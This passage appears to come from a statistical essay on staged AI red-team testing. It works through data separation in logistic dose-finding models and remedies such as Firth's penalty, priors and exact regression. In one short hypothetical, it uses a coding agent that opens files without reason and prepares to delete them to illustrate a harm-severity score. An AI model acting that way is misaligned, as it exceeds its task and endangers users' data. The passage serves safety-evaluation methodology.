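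A trial that starts at the lowest dose and increases it carefully tends to produce separated data. Chen and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the first stage of such a trial will end in overlap when the lower doses are safe. In the sensitivity tests for explosives that Roediger describes, engineers put specimens under different amounts of stress and record whether each one goes off. The common test plans choose stresses that will produce overlap quickly. Doctors cannot give a patient a dangerous dose to improve a curve, but a red team may be able to try a higher level in a sealed environment before deployment.

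### One set of red-team results, two models

Suppose a red team makes 20 attempts at level A and sees no harm, then makes 20 attempts at level B and sees harm three times. Level C is as far above B as B is above A, and nobody has tested it.

| | Harms | Non-harms |
|---|---|---|
| Level A | 0 | 20 |
| Level B | 3 | 17 |
| Level C | – | – |

These results are quasi-completely separated. All the harms are at B, so their average position is always B. The attempts at A must have some weight, so the average position of the non-harms is always between A and B and can never equal that of the harms.

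The two-parameter logistic curve, with A, B and C at positions 0, 1 and 2, can match the observed 15% at B exactly for any slope if β₀ + β₁ is set to log(0.15/0.85), which is −1.73. The likelihood then depends only on the 20 clean attempts at A, which a steeper slope always makes more probable. The table shows the curve as the slope grows, with the rate at B held at 15%. The last column gives the standard error calculated from the curvature of the likelihood at each point.

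| Slope | Rate at A | Rate at C | Log-likelihood | Standard error of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 32% | −9.71 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 57% | −8.93 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.32% | 91% | −8.52 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.04% | 98.6% | −8.46 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 0.0008% | 99.97% | −8.45 | 79 |

The estimates therefore tend to 0% at A, 15% at B and 100% at C. A two-parameter probit curve has the same limits.

The power model with skeleton 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 gives a very different answer. Its log-likelihood is

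ℓ(*a*) = 20 log(1 − 0.05ᵃ) + 3 log(0.15ᵃ) + 17 log(1 − 0.15ᵃ).

At the maximum, the derivative is zero:

20 × 2.996/(0.05⁻ᵃ − 1) + 17 × 1.897/(0.15⁻ᵃ − 1) = 3 × 1.897,

where 2.996 and 1.897 are −log 0.05 and −log 0.15. The right-hand side is 5.69. The left-hand side is 5.79 at *a* = 1.17 and 5.65 at *a* = 1.18, so the solution is between them, at about 1.177. Raising the skeleton values to that power gives the estimated rates.

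| | Observed | Two-parameter logistic | Power model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | 0 of 20 | 0% | 2.9% |
| Level B | 3 of 20 | 15% | 10.7% |
| Level C | not tested | 100% | 24% |

Both columns of estimates come from the same 40 attempts and differ only in the model used. With a target rate of 20%, the next attempt would move to C under the power model but stay at B under the logistic curve.

The two-parameter curve errs in opposite directions on either side of the step. At A it gives a harm rate of zero, which is far too confident because a level with a true harm rate of 5% would still produce 20 clean attempts 36% of the time. At C it gives a harm rate of 100%, although nobody has tried that level. A developer who took these estimates literally might drop the monitoring at A and never test C.

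The likelihood hardly favours the step over gentler curves. The limiting step makes the observed results only 1.6 times as probable as the curve in the table with a 57% harm rate at C does, and about 2.2 times as probable as the fitted power curve does. The estimate still goes to 100% because maximum likelihood takes the best-fitting curve, however small its advantage. The step may be real, since a safeguard could block every attack at A and the extra access at C could make harm almost certain.

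The power model's 24% at C looks more reasonable, but it comes mostly from the skeleton. The skeleton value for C does not appear in the log-likelihood, since there are no results at C. If the developer had guessed 0.20 for C, the same results would have given an estimate of 15%, and a guess of 0.50 would have given 44%. The one-parameter model replaces an absurd extrapolation with an assumption that the 40 attempts cannot test.

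More attempts at B would change the estimate there but leave A at 0% and C at 100%, so the step would remain. Only a harm event at A or a clean result at C could create overlap. With a target of 20%, however, the CRM would not choose C while the estimate there was near 100%, and it would go back to A only if more than 40% of the attempts at B caused harm. The trial could therefore stay at B indefinitely, which Chen and colleagues call the anchoring problem.

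### What the software reports

Statistical software searches for the maximum by improving the estimate in small steps and stops when the improvements become negligible. With separated data, the likelihood keeps rising as the slope grows towards infinity, but by less and less, so the program stops at some finite slope and reports that value as the estimate.

*Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) gives an example from a survey of 659 people about trips to Lake Somerville in Texas. Everybody who had paid the lake's annual user fee had also visited the lake, so the data were quasi-completely separated. Fitting a logistic curve with R's standard `glm()` function gave a coefficient of 15.98 for paying the fee, with a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98. Taken literally, the coefficient means that paying the fee multiplied the odds of a visit by almost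 nine million, while the p-value suggests that the fee made no detectable difference. An analyst who relied on the p-value might remove the best predictor in the data.

The red-team table shows how this contradiction arises. The estimated slope is the difference between the log-odds at B and at A, and its variance is

1/(20*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)) + 1/(20*p*_B(1 − *p*_B)).

As the fitted rate at A approaches zero, the first term grows without limit. In the table, the slope rises from 4 to 10, but its standard error rises from 4 to 79. The slope divided by its standard error, which determines the p-value, therefore falls from 1.0 to 0.13. The longer the program runs, the steeper the curve gets and the less significant its slope appears.

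Very large coefficients and standard errors are useful warning signs, but they do not always appear. Rusch and colleagues refitted the same survey data with a log link, which models the logarithm of the probability instead of the log-odds. The coefficient was now 0.72 and its standard error 0.08, which both look normal, so an analyst looking only at the coefficients would have had no reason to check further. The main sign of trouble was a series of convergence warnings, which R prints during fitting but does not store with the result. This model is a special case, since Sablica and colleagues show that separation can coexist with a finite maximum under a log link.

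The major packages also handle the problem differently:

- SAS starts checking the fitted probabilities after the eighth iteration. If it detects separation, it prints a warning and then reports the results of the last iteration anyway. Rusch and colleagues describe the check as not very reliable for quasi-complete separation.
- SPSS uses a similar check based on fitted probabilities.
- Stata by default removes the predictor responsible, together with the observations it predicts perfectly, and fits the rest. With the red-team results, this would presumably discard the 20 clean attempts at A and leave a single harm rate of 15% for B.
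- R's `glm()` may warn that some fitted probabilities are numerically 0 or 1, but it gave no warning for the logistic fit to the lake survey.

### Testing for separation directly

It is more reliable to test the data for separation before fitting a model. On a single scale of levels, a person can do this by eye, using the two requirements for overlap. If there are several predictors, as when a red team also records the type of attack and the tester's experience, separation may be impossible to see. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can detect it.

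The test gives each attempt a short list of numbers, which Sablica and colleagues call a structure vector. In the red-team example, a harm at position *x* becomes (1, *x*) and a non-harm becomes (−1, −*x*). The results therefore contain only three different vectors:

- harm at B: (1, 1)
- non-harm at B: (−1, −1)
- non-harm at A: (−1, 0)

The program looks for a change in the intercept and slope that makes at least one observed result more probable and none less probable. Multiplying a proposed change by a result's vector, number by number, and adding the products shows how the change affects that result. Lowering the intercept by 1 and raising the slope by 1 gives 0 for both kinds of result at B and +1 for the non-harms at A. The fit at B therefore stays the same while the fit at A improves, and it improves again each time the change is repeated, so the results are separated. The table of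 slopes follows this same path.

The program can also search for positive weights that make all the vectors sum to zero. Such weights exist only if there is overlap. In the example, the second numbers cancel only if the harms and non-harms at B have equal total weight. The first numbers then cancel only if the non-harms at A have zero weight, but every weight must be positive.

Konis (2007) showed in *Linear programming algorithms for detecting separated data in binary logistic regression models* that a test of this kind can run fast enough to be a routine part of fitting. Two R packages, *detectseparation* and the newer *divoRce*, now offer it. Rusch and colleagues, who wrote *divoRce*, added exact arithmetic with fractions. Quasi-complete separation depends on whether certain quantities are exactly zero, which ordinary computer arithmetic can get wrong because it rounds numbers such as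 0.1.

A team that adds results one at a time can stop checking for separation once it finds overlap. Sablica and colleagues point out that more data cannot remove the overlap, as long as the model gains no new predictors. But separation can disappear with the next attempt.

Overlap guarantees a finite estimate, but that estimate may depend heavily on a single result. If the red team makes one attempt at C and it is clean, the results overlap and the two-parameter estimates become 2.1% at A, 10.9% at B and 41% at C. That one attempt lowers the two-parameter estimate at C by 59 percentage points, but it lowers the power model's estimate at C only from 24.2% to 23.5%.

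Finding more harm at the lowest level, A, can make the highest level, C, look much safer. Suppose the team reviews its records and decides that one of the 20 attempts at A did cause harm after all. The two-parameter curve now passes through 5% at A and 15% at B, which gives it a moderate slope, and its estimate for C drops from 100% to 37%.

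## How often does the fit break down in small trials, and what happens to the decisions?

In simulated cancer trials, Chen and colleagues found that separation was common and often lasted until the end of the trial. They compared a two-parameter probit curve with the power model, then tried several fixes for separation.

Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials in each of five scenarios. Each trial had five levels, a target rate of 30% and 60 patients, who entered in groups of three. The first stage began at the lowest level. It moved up after a group without a DLT, stayed after one DLT and moved down after two or three. Once at least one patient had had a DLT and at least one had not, the model chose the level, but it could not skip levels. The MTD was level 1 in scenario 1, level 2 in scenario 2, and so on.

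### How one DLT can anchor a trial

In the first example trial, none of the three patients at level 1 had a DLT and one of the three at level 2 did. That satisfied the heterogeneity requirement, but the results were quasi-completely separated. The two-parameter curve became a step, with estimated DLT risks of 0% at level 1, 33% at level 2 and 100% at levels 3 to 5. Level 2 was closest to the target, so the trial gave it to all 54 remaining patients and never tested levels 3 to 5.

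As in the red-team example, more results at level 2 could not remove the step. The trial would have moved down only if more than 60% of the patients at that level had had DLTs, so an anchored trial does not move down at any DLT rate below twice its target.

The simulation fixes in advance how each patient would react to every level, so Chen and colleagues could rerun the trial on the same patients with a longer first stage. They didn't use the model until there had been at least three DLTs and three non-DLTs. That took seven groups, with one DLT each at levels 2, 3 and 5. The results overlapped because some patients had no DLT at level 3 while another had one at level 2. The rerun reached level 5 by the end.

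A second example trial had the opposite problem, a flat curve. Chen and colleagues do not let the slope go negative. If the observed DLT rates are similar at all levels, or fall as the dose rises, the best available fit is close to a horizontal line, and every level gets the same estimate. This was much rarer than separation. With the two-parameter model, it affected fewer than 1% of runs in every scenario, and the affected trials usually still recommended a reasonable dose.

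### How often the results were separated

Chen and colleagues counted a run as separated if the estimated rate at any level came within 0.0001 of 0 or 1. The table gives the share of such runs when the model started after one DLT and one non-DLT, and when it started after four of each. The last two columns give the average number of patients in the first stage, converted from the numbers of groups in the study's 2025 preprint.

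| Scenario | True DLT rates, levels 1 to 5 | Separated, one of each | Separated, four of each | First-stage patients, one of each | First-stage patients, four of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 45, 55, 65, 75% | 25% | 19% | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 15, 30, 45, 55, 65% | 57% | 32% | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 10, 15, 30, 45, 55% | 61% | 24% | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 5, 10, 15, 30, 45% | 83% | 37% | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 5, 8, 10, 15, 30% | 88% | 40% | 11 | 25 |

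The high shares follow almost directly from the design. The first stage climbs only while there are no DLTs, and with the shorter wait the model takes over at the first one. Unless that DLT happens at level 1, no lower level has had a DLT and no higher level has been tested, so the model starts with separated data. The chance of this is roughly the chance that the first three patients have no DLT: 34% in scenario 1, 61% in scenario 2, 73% in scenario 3 and 86% in scenarios 4 and 5. The simulated shares are close to these figures, which suggests that the data stayed separated in most trials that started that way.

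Waiting for four DLTs makes overlap more likely but does not guarantee it, since all four can occur at the same high dose level. It also lengthens the first stage, which in scenario 5 took 25 of the 60 patients on average, and two-fifths of the runs still ended with a separated fit.

### Which level the trials chose

The power model showed no separation in any scenario, and it chose the correct level more often. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at the MTD. The figures for the two-parameter model come from the preprint.

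| Scenario | Two-parameter, after one of each | Two-parameter, after three of each | Power model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 76% | 86% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 74% |
| 3 | 42% | 58% | 74% |
| 4 | 32% | 57% | 76% |
| 5 | 33% | 70% | 90% |

In scenario 5, the two-parameter model's 33% is only slightly higher than the 30% chance that a trial reaches level 5 in the first stage before its first DLT. To do that, the trial has to get through levels 1 to 4 without a DLT, which has a probability of 0.95³ × 0.92³ × 0.90³ × 0.85³. A trial that has its first DLT at a lower level will probably get stuck at that level.

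A separated fit can still lead to the right choice. In scenario 5, 88% of runs were separated and 33% chose correctly, so at least a fifth of all runs were separated and still chose correctly. In those runs, the step had formed at the MTD. A developer who looked only at the chosen level would see nothing wrong, although the estimates for the other levels would be worthless.

Paoletti and Kramar (2009) had already compared one- and two-parameter models in *A comparison of model choices for the Continual Reassessment Method* and found the two-parameter model weak. Chen and colleagues quote their finding that, when the highest dose is the MTD, the two-parameter model with a likelihood estimator "never picks up the right dose". Chen and colleagues add a count of how often separation occurs, and evidence that it explains much of the poor performance.

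### Four repairs

The first repair is a longer first stage. Waiting for three DLTs and three non-DLTs raised correct selection from 33% to 70% in scenario 5 but had no effect in scenarios 1 and 2. In every scenario, the two-parameter model still selected the correct dose much less often than the power model, which did not improve with a longer wait.

The second repair is to drop a parameter. Besides the power model, Chen and colleagues tried the probit curve with a fixed intercept. It showed no separation either, but its accuracy depended heavily on the intercept chosen. With an intercept of zero, which forces the estimates for levels 4 and 5 above 50%, the curve selected the MTD in 89% of runs in scenario 3 but in none in scenarios 4 and 5. With an intercept of 3, correct selection was between 74% and 89% in all five scenarios. A one-parameter model can therefore fail completely without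 the usual signs of a broken fit if its fixed part rules out the right answer.

The third repair, recalibrating the dose labels, is harder to interpret. A dose label is the number that represents a dose level in the model's formula. Chen and colleagues tried different skeletons and starting values to find the labels that gave the best rate of correct selection across the five scenarios. With these labels and the three-of-each first stage, the two-parameter model chose the MTD in 83%, 74%, 75%, 77% and 86% of runs, about as often as the power model. They conclude that earlier studies may have overstated the power model's superiority because nobody had calibrated the two-parameter model.

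The published figures for the separation remaining in scenario 5 disagree. One comparison shows a fall from 44.2% to 0.2%, while another gives 7.9% after calibration. The journal article describes the latter as a decrease from "5%" to 8%, but the same sentence in the preprint starts from 47%, so the 5% is probably a misprint. The 7.9% figure seems safer than the 0.2% because it comes from the same runs as the correct-selection rates quoted in the journal article.

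It is unclear why calibration works, because separation depends only on the order of the levels, and the new labels keep that order. A trial with no DLT at level 1 and one at level 2 is still separated, and a step is still the best fit. But the original labels ran from −0.675 to 0.385 and the calibrated ones run from −6.514 to −6.331, so the slope must be about six times as large to produce the same step. Most likely, the optimiser stops before reaching that slope and returns a gentler curve. The trial can then try higher levels, where the results may overlap.

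The study contains a hint of this, though the evidence is mixed. When Chen and colleagues selected among several optimisers instead of using their default one, separation after calibration in scenario 5 rose from 7.9% to 16.3%, but in the model with one biomarker the same check sometimes lowered the figure. If the explanation is right, the labels act as an undeclared penalty on steep curves, and the strength of that penalty depends on the software. Chen and colleagues also tuned the labels on the same five scenarios they used to test them. An AI developer would have to guess a suitable set of scenarios before knowing much about the risks.

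### Biomarkers and severity scores

The fourth repair gives the model more information about each patient than whether they had a DLT. Chen and colleagues simulated a biomarker that falls as toxicity builds up, such as a platelet count. They measured it weekly for eight weeks and fitted it jointly with the DLT record.

The benefit depended on how closely the biomarker tracked the DLTs. In scenario 5, with the original labels and the three-of-each first stage, 45% of the two-parameter model's runs were separated and 70% selected the correct dose. Eight readings with a correlation of 0.8 reduced separation to 15% and raised correct selection to 88%. With a correlation of 0.4, separation stayed at about 45% and correct selection reached only 74%. A single reading helped less than eight, and after recalibration its advantage over the plain model mostly disappeared. The general pattern was the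 same in trials of 30 patients, but the gain from eight readings was smaller.

Oddly, adding eight biomarker readings of pure noise also let the anchored example trial move off its dose, and it went on to recommend level 5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra measurements keep the data from dividing cleanly by outcome. That can't fully explain the result, because adding predictors never removes separation. The model can always give them zero weight and keep the step. The trial may instead have moved because the joint model averages over the biomarker to recover a curve for dose alone. Across the full simulations, noise made almost no difference to how often the correct dose was selected.

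In red-teaming, the closest equivalent to a biomarker would be a graded severity score. This is an inference from the cancer simulations, as Chen and colleagues do not discuss AI. A grader might give the coding agent 0 if it stays within its task, a middling score if it opens files it has no reason to open, and a high score if it prepares to delete them and then stops. Scoring the session after each action would give repeated measurements, like the weekly blood tests.

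The score would have to predict harm events about as well as the best simulated biomarker did, and a team that has seen one or two harm events has no good way to check that. Grading is difficult even in medicine. *Dual-criterion Dose Finding Designs Based on Dose-Limiting Toxicity and Tolerability* (2024) notes that phase 1 trials commonly assess 20 to 30 types of toxicity, and that the variety of types and grades is a practical problem for designs that use them. A red team would have the same difficulty deciding whether a leaked password is worse than a corrupted backup.

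### When harm is rarer than in a cancer trial

All five of Chen and colleagues' scenarios contain a dose level with a 30% DLT rate. Harm events in an AI test may be far less common. In *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, Chang (2026) fitted ordinary logistic regression to simulated data with three predictors and average event rates of 1% and 0.5%, running 1,000 repetitions for each sample size.

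| Event rate | Sample size | Average number of events | Samples with no events | Unstable fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 38% | 67% |
| 1% | 500 | 5.0 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 19.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 2.5 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 10.0 | 0% | 1.7% |

Chang called a fit unstable if the sample contained only one kind of outcome, the program failed to converge, or the coefficients or fitted probabilities were extreme. These criteria are a proxy for separation, not a direct test. Instability seems to depend more on the number of events than on the number of observations. Hardly any fits were unstable when samples averaged ten or more events, but most were when they averaged one or fewer.

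Adding predictors makes unstable fits much more common. With 1,000 observations and a 1% event rate, 80% of fits were unstable with 20 predictors, and all were unstable with 50. A red team that records many details of each attempt could easily end up with that many predictors.

Chang found the same thing in real data from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, an American study in which 1.5% of the records describe people in poor health. With six predictors, the fit was unstable in 77% of random samples of 200 records, 30% of samples of 500 and 3.5% of samples of 1,000.

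Chang's predictors varied at random, which gave events and non-events a chance to overlap, whereas a dose-finding trial climbs carefully from the lowest level, which keeps them apart. Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts at each level, moves up after a batch with no harm events, and fits a two-parameter curve after the first harm event. As in the cancer trials, the data are separated at the first fit unless that event happens at the lowest level. Separation therefore becomes more likely as the harm rate at the lowest level falls. The chance of no harm events in the first batch is 37% if that rate is 1%, 90% if it is 0.1%, and 99% if it is 0.01%.

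### What anchoring would do to a staged AI test

In a cancer trial, anchoring usually leads to underdosing. The first DLT may occur by chance at a dose well below the MTD, but the fitted model then predicts certain harm at every higher dose. The remaining patients get too little of the drug, and later phases may test a dose that is too weak to work.

For an AI system, the same error would keep deployment at an overly restricted stage. That would sometimes be tolerable in a safety procedure, but when the target is low, a single harm event can have a large effect. Suppose the target is 1%, the team makes 20 attempts per level, levels 1 and 2 are clean, and one attempt at level 3 causes harm. The two-parameter estimates are 0% at levels 1 and 2, 5% at level 3 and 100% at level 4. The estimate for level 3 is four percentage points from the target and the estimate for level 2 is one point away,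 so the test returns to level 2.

Clean attempts at level 2 then change nothing, because the estimate there is already zero, and nobody is testing level 3 any more. Only a harm event at a lower level could end the deadlock. If the true rate at level 2 is 0.1%, the first such event would take about 1,000 attempts on average. Yet a level whose true rate is exactly on target has an 18% chance of at least one harm event in 20 attempts.

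Anchoring can also keep a trial at too high a level if a lucky run of clean results carries it past the right one before the first harm event. In Chen and colleagues' scenario 4, about 13% of trials would reach level 5 without a DLT lower down. The true DLT rate at level 5 is 45%, but a trial with a separated fit would stay there unless more than 60% of its patients had DLTs. An AI test that anchored too high in this way would also estimate a harm rate of zero for every stage below.

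Developers might not follow an anchored model for long anyway. An estimate of 100% for a stage that nobody has tried is easy to dismiss, especially when it is delaying a release. The investigators in the leukaemia trial described earlier overruled their model when it recommended jumping to the highest dose, and a company would have a commercial reason to overrule a model that recommended against any escalation.

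## What do penalties and priors put in place of the missing data?

When results are separated, we cannot distinguish a steep curve from a vertical step using the test results alone. A penalty or a prior adds information from outside the tests, which makes the estimates finite. How much the tests still influence the estimate at a given level depends on the number of harm events and whether that level was tested.

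### Firth's penalty

In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed a way to reduce the bias of maximum-likelihood estimates in small samples. In logistic regression, it adds one term to the log-likelihood ℓ(β):

ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) + ½ log |XᵀW(β)X|.

Here β holds the intercept and the slope. X has one row per attempt, containing a 1 and the position of the level, and W gives each attempt the weight *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's harm probability. The vertical bars stand for the determinant, which measures how much information the attempts would give about β if the curve were true. An attempt gives the most information when *p* is 1/2 and almost none when *p* is close to 0 or 1.

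Jeffreys' 1946 prior is proportional to the square root of the same determinant. Its logarithm is Firth's extra term, so in logistic regression the penalised estimate is also the most probable value of β under Jeffreys' prior.

Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, proved that the penalised estimates are always finite, provided no predictor is redundant. If any coefficient goes to infinity, the determinant falls to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity. The log-likelihood cannot offset this because it never exceeds zero, so the maximum must lie at a finite point. They also proved that the determinant is largest when every probability is 50%, so the penalty pulls the fitted probabilities towards 50%. Both results also hold for probit curves, although the penalty no longer coincides with Firth's bias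 correction in that case.

For a single level with *k* harms in *n* attempts, the determinant is *np*(1 − *p*). Apart from a constant, the penalised log-likelihood is then

(*k* + ½) log *p* + (*n* − *k* + ½) log(1 − *p*),

and its maximum is at *p* = (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1). The penalty has the same effect as adding half a harm and half a non-harm to the record. Twenty clean attempts give an estimate of 2.4%, a hundred give 0.5% and a thousand give 0.05%. This is an improvement on maximum likelihood, which gives zero in all three cases. But the half event is a convention, and when no attempt has caused harm it is the only thing keeping the estimate above zero.

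### The untested level again

In the red-team example, 20 attempts at level A were clean, 3 of 20 at level B caused harm, and nobody tested level C. With two tested levels, the determinant splits into one factor per level, so the penalty adds 0.5 to each of the four counts. The estimated harm rate is 0.5/21, or 2.4%, at A and 3.5/21, or 16.7%, at B. On the log-odds scale these are −3.71 and −1.61, a rise of 2.10. Another rise of 2.10 brings C to 0.49, a harm rate of 62%.

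| | Observed | Two-parameter logistic | Power model | Logistic with Firth's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | 0 of 20 | 0% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Level B | 3 of 20 | 15% | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| Level C | not tested | 100% | 24% | 62% |

The 62% looks more sensible than 100%, but it is still an extrapolation along an assumed logistic curve. A probit curve through the same two penalised rates gives 52% at C. If C were only half as far above B as B is above A, the logistic curve would give 36%, and nobody has a way to measure the distance between two stages of deployment.

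The strength of the penalty also affects the estimates. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) includes a weakened version that replaces the factor ½ in front of the logarithm with 0.1. In the red-team example, this amounts to adding a tenth of an event to each count, and the estimate for C rises to 87%. Adding a whole event lowers it to 51%. Over the same range, the estimate for B only moves between 15% and 18%, because B has three real harm events and C has no results. Refitting with two or three strengths takes little work and shows which estimates depend on the test results.

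### When every attempt is clean

Suppose all 20 attempts at B had been clean too. The penalised estimate would then be 2.4% at A, B and C. The curve is flat because A and B had the same number of attempts and the penalty adds half an event to each. The results provide no evidence that C, which was not tested, is as safe as A.

If the numbers of attempts differ, the penalty creates a slope of its own:

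| Clean attempts at A | Clean attempts at B | Estimate at A | Estimate at B | Estimate at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 100 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The last two rows both describe 120 clean attempts, but the estimates for C differ by a factor of about a hundred. A team that follows good practice by testing the higher level more thoroughly gets a curve on which risk falls as access widens.

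*Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) describes this problem in political science data. One example contains 62 wars in 454,814 yearly records of pairs of countries in which at most one had nuclear weapons, and none in 805 records of pairs in which both did. Adding half an event gives the nuclear pairs a war rate of 0.062%, compared with 0.014% for the other pairs. The penalised fit therefore estimates that war is more than four times as likely between two nuclear powers, although the data contain no such war. In a second example, on economic sanctions, the estimated effect was also reversed, and it was statistically significant.

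A red team could see the same reversal after a real harm event. If 100 attempts at A produce no harm and 10,000 attempts at B produce one, the penalised estimates are 0.5% at A, 0.015% at B and 0.0005% at C. The fitted risk falls at each step from A to C, even though the only harm occurred at B, the higher of the two levels tested.

### Overestimating rare harms

The penalty pulls probabilities towards 50%, so on average it overestimates how often rare events happen. Puhr and colleagues illustrate this with 5 events among 100 people in one group and 1 among 5 in another. The penalised rates are 5.4% and 25%, and their average over all 105 people is 11.6% higher than the observed rate. In simulations with ten predictors, the overestimate reached 19.4% in data sets with more than 20 expected events each.

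Puhr and colleagues show that the penalty adds about (*p* + 1)/2 imaginary events to a model with *p* predictors. If a team makes a thousand attempts that cause no harm, the estimated harm rate is therefore about 0.05% with no predictors, but about 0.5% if the model includes ten details of each attempt as predictors.

Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections. One keeps the penalised slope but refits the intercept so that the average prediction equals the observed rate. In the red-team example, this lowers the estimates to 1.8% at A, 13.2% at B and 55% at C. The other adds a predictor that distinguishes the imaginary observations from the real ones. Both gave more accurate predictions than the plain penalty in the simulations. But neither helps when no harm has occurred, because the observed rate is then zero and forcing the average prediction to match it makes every estimate zero.

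Confidence intervals have a related weakness. Kosmidis and Firth point out that a finite number of attempts allows only finitely many estimates, all of them finite, so the usual interval can never contain some extreme true values. With 20 attempts and no harm, the standard 95% interval around the penalised estimate runs from about 0.14% to 30%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the interval lies entirely above it even when no harm occurs, and further above it after any harm event, so in this case the error is on the cautious side.

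### Weakly informative priors

A statistician can instead state a prior for each coefficient directly. *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) notes that a change of 5 in the log-odds is very large, since it moves a probability from 1% to 50% or from 50% to 99%. It recommends a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, centred on zero, with a scale of 2.5 for the slopes of standardised predictors and 10 for the intercept. The slope prior makes changes larger than 5 in the log-odds between a low and a high value of a predictor unlikely but not impossible.

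With these defaults, the most probable curve for the original red-team results gives 2.1% at A, 13.2% at B and 52% at C. The estimate for C again depends on a chosen value, in this case the slope scale. It is 20% with a scale of 1 and 73% with a scale of 5.

If all 40 attempts at A and B are clean, the default priors give an estimate of 0.2% at every level, about a tenth of the figure from Firth's penalty. The estimate is this low because the wide prior on the intercept allows average probabilities as low as one in a billion. Gelman and colleagues made that prior wide because using the narrower scale of 2.5 for the intercept as well would amount to assuming that the average probability lies between 1% and 99%, which may be wrong for rare conditions. The narrower scale would raise the estimate to 0.8%, so an AI developer that tolerates a harm rate of 0.5% could pass or fail the same clean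 record by changing this default.

Statisticians disagree about which default is best. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, argues that Jeffreys' prior often adds too much information, giving smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even highly sceptical priors. Beiser-McGrath prefers independent Cauchy priors because they keep the sign of the estimated effect consistent with the data. Ghosh, in *Cauchy and other shrinkage priors for logistic regression*, warns that the Cauchy's heavy tails can make a coefficient's posterior mean unreasonably large under separation, or leave it undefined, and suggests normal priors, which have lighter tails.

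The disagreement persists because the likelihood is flat far out in the direction of separation, so the data give no reason to prefer one large slope over another. Rainey proves in the *Technical Appendix for “Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models”* that the updated distribution of the coefficient is proportional to the prior in that region.

For this reason, Rainey recommends working out what a prior implies about the quantity of interest before relying on it. To do this roughly for the red-team example, one can fix the rate at B at 15%, ignore the results at A, and draw upward slopes from the default Cauchy prior. The median rate at C is then 68%, and the middle half of the draws runs from 33% to 99%. A developer who finds that range implausible should change the prior before looking at the fitted curve.

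### The CRM's own priors

The original CRM has a prior on the power *a*, and that prior also keeps the estimates finite after clean results. The table shows the red-team example under exponential priors with three different means, using the skeleton values 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. The figures are based on the most probable value of *a*. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher used the average instead, which would change the figures somewhat.

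| Prior mean of *a* | Estimate at C, all 40 attempts clean | Estimate at C, three harms at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 28% |
| 1 | 8.9% | 26% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 25% |

Changing the prior hardly affects the estimate when there are three harm events, but changes it by more than a factor of two when there are none. In both columns, the estimate for C still depends heavily on the skeleton, so a sensitivity check should vary the skeleton as well as the prior.

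A prior can also be expressed as pseudo-data. O'Quigley and Conaway describe inventing observations that reflect the initial guesses and giving them a chosen weight relative to the real ones. Ordinary software can then fit both together. Suppose the team adds one imaginary attempt at each level and counts it as a fraction of a harm equal to the skeleton value. After 40 clean attempts, the estimate for C is 7.2%. With ten imaginary attempts per level, it is 19%. Pseudo-data make the strength of the prior easy to discuss, because a safety committee can ask whether its guess about C deserves as much weight as ten tests.

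O'Quigley and Conaway also describe priors that try not to favour any level. One divides the possible values of *a* into ranges, each of which makes a different level the MTD, and gives every range the same probability. This would hardly be neutral in a safety test of an AI system with four deployment levels, because the test would start with a 25% probability that the highest level is the right one.

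Another approach is to widen a normal prior until further widening no longer affects how well the method chooses a level in simulated trials. This is a reasonable check for trials in which some harms will occur. After a series with no harms, however, widening the prior keeps pushing the estimates towards zero, and they never settle.

### Exact logistic regression

Exact logistic regression, which uses neither a penalty nor a prior, treats the total number of harms as fixed and counts the ways they could have been distributed across the attempts. In the red-team example, three harms among 40 attempts could have fallen in 9,880 ways. All three are at B in 1,140 of them, so if both levels were equally risky, this would happen 11.5% of the time.

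The same count gives a 95% lower confidence limit of 0.61 for the ratio of the odds of harm at B to the odds at A, so the results do not rule out that B is slightly safer. There is no upper limit. The best-fitting ratio is still infinite, so software usually reports instead the ratio at which all three harms would occur at B half of the time. Here it is about 4.2, compared with 8.2 under Firth's penalty.

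Exact regression assumes a logistic curve and independent attempts, but nothing about the likely size of the slope. It has no prior to vary, and the missing upper limit makes clear how little the results reveal. However, fixing the total number of harms removes the intercept from the calculation, so the method can compare A with B but does not directly give the harm rate at either, which the CRM needs to choose a level. If no attempt causes harm, there is only one way to distribute zero harms, and the method gives no information about the slope.

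Rusch and colleagues list exact regression, penalties and priors among the remedies for separation, and note that R, SAS and Stata all offer exact regression and Firth's penalty. They also mention a view, which they trace to Geyer, that these remedies do not really solve the inference problem. The calculations above support that view for an untested level.

### How the repairs perform in practice

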